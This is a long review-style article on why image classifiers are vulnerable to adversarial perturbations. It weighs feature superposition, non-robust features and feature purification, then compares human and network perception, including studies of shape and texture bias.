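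Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. But Ilyas and colleagues' account seems to offer one. If adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, its activations contain fewer features to reconstruct, whether or not the remaining ones overlap less.

They also counted the active dictionary directions in the last stage of a network. The average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under an iterative attack, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. A single-step attack raised it only to 128, so adversarial images do not always activate many more features. If the autoencoders were trained only on clean images, they may represent adversarial ones poorly, which could inflate the count.

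### Predicting the attack

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) went further and predicted the perturbations themselves. The proposal that similar feature layouts explain transfer comes from the paper's first version, from October 2025.

Their main task has $k$ classes. Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear encoder $W_e$ compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, and a linear decoder scores each class by projecting onto a direction $w_c$. The correct label can be recalculated after any perturbation, which avoids the dispute over whether an attack has changed the true class. The perturbation that does most to raise class $t$ over class $s$ within an L2 budget is

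$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s) .$$

Successful perturbations found by projected gradient descent had an average cosine similarity with this formula of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations had a similarity of about zero. The formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores in a linear network, so any competent gradient attack should come close to it.

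When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct label. When one class had to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

An independent team repeated the toy experiments in 2026 and posted the results on LessWrong. The table compares their robust accuracies with the original ones.

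| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The trend is the same, although some values differ considerably. The replicators trained their networks four times as long. They also gave the attack random starting points and restarts, which the paper describes but the published code lacked.

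The replication's perturbations matched the formula almost perfectly, even when the classes were at right angles and the attacks failed. The match therefore confirms that the attack follows the gradient, while the evidence for interference comes from the success rates. The replication covered only the toy classifier, not the experiments on images.

### Transfer through similar layouts

If two networks arrange their features in the same way, apart from a rotation, the overlaps between features are the same in both, and so is the best perturbation. A perturbation that works on one network can fail on another that arranges its features differently. Suppose one network stores four features in a plane, with cat opposite wheel and grass opposite sky, while another puts cat opposite grass and wheel opposite sky. Lowering "wheel" raises the "cat" reading in the first network but doesn't change it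 in the second, where the cat and wheel directions are at right angles.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement by changing how often classes appeared together in the data. When classes were independent of each other, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and about 5% of attacks transferred. When some classes tended to appear together, the arrangements became more alike, and the transfer rate rose as high as 98%. The replication found the same trend, and also found that features that often appear together can merge into one direction when the network has too few dimensions.

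Similar layouts could also explain Nakkiran's non-transferring examples. An attack that must leave ten other networks unaffected could use overlaps found only in the target network.

### From toy tasks to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer to create superposition in an image classifier. In the October 2025 version, they trained the transformer on CIFAR-10 and then added layers of different widths. Clean accuracy was 81% with ten dimensions and 54% with two. With narrower layers, robust accuracy was also a smaller share of clean accuracy, and more attacks transferred between networks. The final paper extends the experiments to CIFAR-100, STL-10 and a small version of ImageNet. It also reports the effect without a narrow layer, when a penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network used.

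A narrow layer makes classes overlap, but it also discards information. This makes the network's predictions less confident, and networks with less confident predictions are easier to fool. These experiments therefore don't isolate interference as well as the toy task does.

Overlap between class directions can't be the main cause of fragility in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Such a network often has hundreds of dimensions before its output layer and only ten classes, so it has room to store the classes at right angles, yet its robust accuracy is close to zero. If interference is responsible, it must occur mostly between other features, probably in earlier layers, where nobody has a list of the features or their directions.

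Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary. They trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. The network solved the task with sine and cosine waves, which it stored in directions at right angles to each other, but small perturbations that disturbed these waves still made it give wrong answers. None of the attacks transferred to networks that used waves of other frequencies.

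### Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

If overlap makes networks fragile, making them robust should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training sometimes has the opposite effect. They used a sparse autoencoder to find each feature's share $p_i$ of a layer's total activation and calculated the number of effective features as

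$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big) .$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, $F$, by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known answer.

Adversarial training increased the number of effective features on simple two-class tasks, in some cases doubling it, but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. The effect also depended on network size. Networks with one hidden layer of eight units always lost features, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many.

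Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one without it has to drop some features. This contradicts the prediction that robustness always means less superposition. It may still be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's results, because a ResNet-18 is small for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and would probably lose features.

The measure does not show whether interference causes fragility. It reflects how widely activation is spread over features, but not the angles between them. A robust network could hold more features, arranged so that an attacker gains less from the overlaps. An increase from a low starting point might not involve superposition, since features only have to overlap once they outnumber the neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as unresolved whether reducing overlap in a network of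 fixed capacity would make it more robust without harming its performance.

Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* connects overlap with non-robust features. In its toy data, 30 of 100 features had values of up to 6, while the other 70 never exceeded 0.2. Adversarial training dropped these 70 non-robust features, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. On this view, superposition falls because the network has fewer features to store. The data almost guaranteed this result, though, because the perturbations had a typical length of about 1. They could easily swamp any weak feature, so keeping one would have helped the network little.

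### The argument from width and depth

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had already disputed the link in a February 2023 post on the Alignment Forum. He argued that Elhage and colleagues had shown only a correlation, and that a network with more features might be more fragile simply because an attacker has more of them to exploit. The later experiments with features at right angles answer part of this objection, at least for toy networks.

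Casper also criticised the measure of features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. In many networks, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant changes this measure without changing any predicted label. Casper accepted a commenter's correction that the toy networks use the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so rescaling them would change the output.

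Casper and the commenter disagreed mainly about how a network's shape affects superposition. Casper reasoned that narrow layers should have more superposition, so deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size and performance. But Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, had found that deep, narrow networks were more robust. The commenter saw no reason to expect more superposition in a deep, narrow network if it has the same number of neurons and learns the same features. Casper answered that a narrow layer must hold more information per neuron to represent the same amount about an image.

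Casper's answer is reasonable for a single layer, but a deep network does not need to hold every feature in every layer. Huang and colleagues' comparison is also a weak test of the hypothesis. They matched networks by computation, not by number of parameters, and trained all of them adversarially. According to Bereska and colleagues, adversarial training changes the number of features in a way that depends on width, so the narrow networks may have had no more superposition than the wide ones.

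*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that reducing either width or depth in the later layers improved robustness, up to a limit. This counts against the idea that extra width always helps, but the paper didn't measure superposition, so it doesn't show whether overlap between features affects robustness.

### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) describe a similar weakness that does not require features to overlap. In their model, each image is a sparse combination of features whose directions are all at right angles to each other, plus noise. The label depends on a weighted sum of the features. They prove that ordinary training gives a network with one hidden layer nearly perfect accuracy on clean data but almost none under attack, even with unlimited training data.

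This happens because each step of gradient descent moves a neuron's weights slightly in a direction that correlates with the label on average. The neuron therefore accumulates small amounts of nearly all the other features in addition to the ones it has learned to detect. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a dense mixture.

Suppose a neuron detects one feature with weight 1 and has a weight of 0.05 on each of 1,000 others. If ten of the others are present, each with a random value of 1 or −1, they typically change the neuron's input by 0.16. An attacker who shifts all 1,000 by 0.02 in the same direction changes the input by 1. The arithmetic is the same as for interference, although these features do not overlap.

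The two accounts differ on what a network must change to become robust. If overlap is the problem, the network has to drop features, find more dimensions or rearrange what it stores. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, adversarial training only has to remove the mixtures, and it mostly doesn't add robust features or delete fragile ones. In AlexNet and ResNet-34, they found that most neurons' weights pointed in nearly the same direction before and after adversarial training. But the adversarial training started from the ordinary network's weights, which makes some similarity likely under any theory. Bereska and colleagues also measured large changes in the number of effective features, which fit Allen-Zhu and Li's account poorly, at least if the count reflects real features.

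Purification explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks without assuming that the networks lay out their features similarly. The mixtures come from the data and from gradient descent, not from the random starting weights, so separately trained networks acquire similar ones. A mixture also correlates with the label, so it seems to be a useful, non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. The theory therefore combines parts of both accounts, because the network detects sensible features but also picks up a fragile pattern that predicts the label.

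### Where interference and non-robust features differ

The relabelling experiments distinguish the two explanations most clearly. If photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the class, a new network can learn them from perturbed images with the wrong labels. If interference is the only cause, the perturbation that makes a network classify a dog as a cat consists largely of unrelated features, such as wheels and grass, that happen to overlap with "cat" in that network. Learning to associate those features with cats would not help a new network recognise real cats, so the fixed-target experiment should probably fail. But the new networks did far better than guessing.

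Gorton and Lewis reply that adversarial perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. This reply works if the overlaps reflect real regularities, as when features that tend to occur with cats are stored close to "cat". Stevinson and colleagues' experiments with correlated classes make such overlaps plausible. But in that case the new network succeeds because the perturbation contains patterns that predict the class in real photographs, which is the features account's explanation.

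The toy task with independent classes would allow a cleaner test. Its data contain no fragile patterns that predict the label, but networks trained on it are still vulnerable. If a second network trained on relabelled examples from this task failed on clean inputs, accidental interference alone could not explain the result on photographs.

The explanations also suggest different remedies. If interference is the cause, giving a network more dimensions for the same set of features should make it more robust, even with ordinary training on the same data. If non-robust features are the cause, the extra dimensions should make little difference, because those features would still help to predict the label. A larger network may use the extra dimensions to learn more features, so a test would have to hold the set of features fixed, which is currently possible only in toy tasks.

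### Interference and the learned manifold

Interference would let a network have high accuracy on the data manifold but poor robustness off it. Photographs activate few features at once, so the errors from overlap stay small. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce.

In the example with 1,000 overlapping features, the network's "cat" reading is the true cat value plus 0.05 times the value of each other feature. The boundary where this reading reaches a given value is tilted about 58° from the boundary for the cat value alone. Tanay and Griffin described this kind of tilt, but interference explains it without relying on overfitting.

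The same tilt would enlarge the perceptual manifold. An input with no cat in it can get a high "cat" reading if enough other features are slightly active, so the network would accept many images that people reject. The network could still have the right concept of a cat, since the mismatch would come from other features adding to the "cat" reading.

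## What people see in perturbed images, and the role of shape and texture

All the explanations so far assume that people see the same object before and after an attack. This assumption is the first premise of the argument from adversarial examples, and it conflates three claims: that people do not notice the change, that they give the picture the same label, and that the change does not affect their visual processing.

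An adversarial example only has to satisfy the second claim, since a viewer can notice static on a photograph of a cat and still call it a cat. The third claim matters because Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as patterns that networks use and people do not. If these patterns influenced people slightly, people and networks would differ only in how much they use them.

The first claim is sometimes true for a trivial reason. In a well-known example, a perturbation makes a network label a panda "gibbon". Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that this perturbation is smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps, so an ordinary image file cannot store it. A viewer would see the original panda on the screen, so the example is not evidence about human vision.

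### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues built perturbations that they hoped would fool people as well as networks. Each one had to fool ten networks at once, and a simulated retina blurred the parts of the image away from its centre. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and large enough to notice. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns, and then chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

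As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept its strength and statistics but broke its alignment with the picture. Participants made more errors when the perturbation was upright. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

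In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, participants had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an image of an airplane that an attack had pushed towards "dog", with a budget of 40/255. They chose the attacker's class more often than expected by chance. This is better evidence that the perturbations carried information about the class, because damage to the image alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

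Viewers without a time limit generally gave the original label. However, when Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made errors 13.5% of the time with the perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped control. The researchers acknowledge that such large perturbations may simply have covered important details.

### Small biases without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255 and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. An attack had pushed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and the one that looked more like a truck in others. Someone who preferred the cleaner picture would pick the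 same copy both times.

Participants chose the copy that the networks favoured about 56% of the time on average. At the smallest perturbation budget, they chose it 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If every choice at that budget was either determined by the perturbation or a random guess, the perturbation determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

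Participants made few errors when classifying single pictures, even at 16/255, so the second claim held but the third failed. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite brain scans in which early visual cortex responded differently to adversarial perturbations than to Gaussian noise, but such a difference need not affect what a person reports.

People may have responded to traces of robust features, like those Goh found in ordinary perturbations, so the bias does not show that they use non-robust features. A comparison of two kinds of network also suggests this. Participants were more likely to see the attacker's class in perturbations from a self-attention network, which can compare distant parts of an image directly, than in those from a convolutional network, which starts from small neighbourhoods and combines them. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences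 correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength.

### Guessing a network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can work out how a network classifies images that look meaningless. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 participants in total. In most of them, participants had to guess which label a machine had given an image. Many of the images were patterns and static that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet.

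In one experiment, participants chose among 48 labels, and 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this statistic is a poor measure of how much participants agreed with the network. Someone who matched the network on 2 of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it, and by this measure about 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed too. They recalculated the results as average agreement per image.

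| Images | Labels or images to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, network's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, network's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits, excluding the original digit | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
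| Objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

People agreed with the network more often than chance throughout, but how often depended on the wrong answers offered. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and offered alternatives that shared visible features with them. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had been over 99% confident when choosing among all 1,000 classes.

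They also made new static images with a gradient attack, and agreement between people and the networks fell to chance. Agreement was no higher for images that fooled at least nine of ten networks than for the earlier patterns. People therefore seem to use colours and simple shapes to rule out labels, which is much weaker than recognising the object.

Zhou and Firestone anticipated part of this objection. They note that a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, whereas a classifier has to choose a label. They also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the perturbed panda. Their images mostly have visible patterns, so the experiments are more informative about the perceptual manifold than about faint perturbations of photographs. The mismatch on the perceptual manifold largely remains, because people do not accept most of these images as members of the network's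 class.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

The perturbations in the experiments described so far came mostly from networks with ordinary training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared perturbations from ordinary networks with those from adversarially trained ones. Their 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed.

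The largest L2 budget in the main comparison was 30, which for images with 150,528 values means a typical change of 20 brightness steps per value. This budget is about five times the greatest L2 length that a limit of 4/255 per value allows, but small next to the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs. Random perturbations of this length do not stop people from recognising the object, and perturbations made with the ordinary network had little effect either.

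When the perturbations came from a robust network, about 90% of reports no longer named the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, participants reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target within the same perturbation budget had no measurable effect. Increasing the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds did little to help participants recognize the original animal.

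These pictures are not adversarial examples by the usual definition, because people no longer see the original class. But they show that people's stability under earlier attacks was weaker evidence of robustness than it seemed. Neither random noise nor an attack optimized against an ordinary network is designed to exploit weaknesses in human vision. Nobody can compute a person's input gradient, so any measured human robustness is an upper bound, as it is for networks tested with AutoAttack.

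People are still much less sensitive to perturbations than ordinary networks are. Gaziv and colleagues needed a perturbation budget of at least about 9 to push the target class above 10% of people's reports, which is 60 times the length of the perturbations that fooled the ImageNet network of Shamir and colleagues. The gap between people and robust networks is much smaller. The same amount of disruption took a perturbation only about twice as large for people as for a robust network.

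The best results came from networks trained with an L2 budget of 3. Training with a budget of 1 made the perturbations much less effective on people, and a budget of 10 brought no improvement. Srinivas and colleagues similarly found that gradients are most readable at an intermediate level of robustness.

Gaziv and colleagues also started from static instead of photographs. Within the same limit of 30, participants reported the target animal 70% of the time. This is a problem for the argument that human concepts have few dimensions. In the toy model of Salvatore and colleagues, a region with 20 dimensions would be about 158 away from static in images of this size. A region only 30 away would need more than 145,000 of the 150,528 dimensions.

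The comparison is rough, because participants had to pick one of nine animals and many of the pictures were unconvincing. But people can evidently see a faint animal through strong static, so the dimension of a set of clean photographs is a poor estimate of the dimension of the set of images people accept as pictures of an animal.

### Human accuracy at the usual budget

On CIFAR-10, the standard perturbation limit of 8/255 is large enough to change what some pictures show. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled it. Three team members classified the attacked images and then the originals.

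Assuming the raters would have correctly classified the 7,371 images on which the attack failed, their average accuracy on the whole test set was 90.46%, which implies about 64% on the images that fooled the network. Part of the shortfall comes from the images themselves, which are tiny and often unclear. The raters were roughly 25 points more accurate on the unaltered originals, but still misclassified about a tenth of them.

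The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. An image counted as valid if one person identified it with high confidence, or if at least two of the four raters (three people and GPT-4) were right. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

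The second claim therefore fails for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images at the standard budget, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. Adversarial training relies on the same claim, but Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce invalid images, which would train the network on labels that people reject.

From their training runs, they predict that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality, close to the human estimate. The match is suggestive but could be partly a coincidence, because the human figure depends on three raters and on attacks aimed at one network. An attacker who could target people directly would presumably lower their accuracy further.

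A classifier can score above 90%, and the one that Chen and colleagues built from stored test images reached 100%. A network could exceed 90% by keeping the original label on pictures that now look like something else, but that would be a fault under the third sense of learning the manifold. About 90% is therefore a reasonable target for a network that should agree with people. The best adversarially trained model in Bunzel's collection is still about 15 points below that.

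### Shape against texture

If people and networks respond so differently to small changes, they may also be using different visible properties. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the images using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of a second.

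They showed 1,280 such images to ten people and four networks, with 16 classes to choose from. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either object:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}} .$$

The formula excludes answers that match neither object. To reduce reliance on texture, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting.

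Later studies applied the test to much larger models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported the closest match to people at the time. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images, including InstructBLIP.

| Viewer or model | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
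| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized images | 81% |
| Vision transformer with 22 billion parameters | 87% |
| InstructBLIP with the Flan-T5-xl language model | 68.2% |

The large transformer was also trained on far more data than the older networks, so its score can't be attributed to size alone. Among the models that answer questions, those with larger language models did not reliably have a higher shape bias, and GPT-4V had one of the lowest scores.

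Texture is an effective shortcut on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that classify an image by combining evidence from patches of only 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline. Such a network had the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When it was trained and tested on the stylized images instead, the figure fell to 10.0%.

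Other researchers dispute how well the test separates shape from texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture often includes colours and pieces of outline, and that it covers the background as well as the object. The human participants also answered by clicking on icons showing each object's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing texture from the background, without changing the networks, raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on stylized images did.

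Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They smoothed away texture while preserving edges, or cut each image into tiles and shuffled them. Twenty people took part. The figures below show accuracy on the altered images as a share of each viewer's accuracy on the unaltered ones.

| Viewer or model | Texture smoothed | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
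| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

They conclude that older networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the parts of an object, rather than on texture. The shuffling result supports this, because the basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy even though small tiles preserve texture. The smoothing result is less convincing because, by the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges, which could themselves confuse a network.

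### Coarse structure and fine detail

Spatial frequency lets us compare people and networks without defining shape or texture. Low frequencies describe slow changes in brightness across an image, such as a dark body against a bright sky, and high frequencies describe fine detail. An L2 budget weights all frequencies equally, but photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, so a small perturbation can overwhelm fine detail much more easily than a large outline.

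This suggests that robust training should make networks depend less on fine detail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both made networks more robust to corruptions concentrated at high frequencies, but less robust to those concentrated at low frequencies, such as fog and changes in contrast. People, by contrast, handle both kinds of corruption fairly well.

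Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured the frequencies in networks' input gradients and found that the frequencies to which a network was most sensitive depended on its training data, training method and architecture. A filter that removed high frequencies, and with them fine detail, would therefore not protect every network.

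People also recognise objects using a narrower range of frequencies than networks do. The human range is about one octave, so its highest frequency is about twice its lowest. *VFA* (2024) found that networks' range narrows towards the human value as models grow, and extrapolated that a model with about 31 billion parameters would reach it. Model size is unlikely to be the only cause, since further training on ImageNet widened the range again.

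### Does shape bring robustness, or robustness shape?

Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on stylized as well as ordinary images were more robust to noise, weather effects and other corruptions. A standard measure of corruption error fell from 76.7 to 69.3. These corruptions were not chosen to fool the network, so the result is weak evidence about robustness to attacks. Burgert and colleagues cite work in which stylized training improved robustness to corruption independently of shape bias.

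*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) links robustness and reliance on shape to training that imitates the development of human vision. But training that produces both does not show that one causes the other.

Human-like use of shape is not enough to make a network robust. CLIP came closest to people in the tests by Burgert and colleagues, but image encoders of this general kind are still vulnerable to small perturbations. An attacker can exploit any faint feature that affects the output, even if the network relies mainly on shape when shape and texture conflict.

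The evidence that adversarial training makes networks rely on shape is somewhat better, but mostly indirect. The gradients of robust networks outline objects, and perturbations made using these networks change which animal people report seeing. Both findings show that robust networks respond to visible structure, but neither compares shape with texture. The details that Engstrom and colleagues extracted from a robust network included textures such as stripes.

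The link between shape and robustness is also probably not simple, because robustness depends on contrast. If a grey cat differs in brightness from a grey wall by only 0.05, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can erase its outline. A zebra's stripes may differ by 0.5, and the same attack would leave them clearly visible. Shape tends to be robust because large objects often stand out from their surroundings, but a high-contrast texture can also be robust, and a faint outline may not be.
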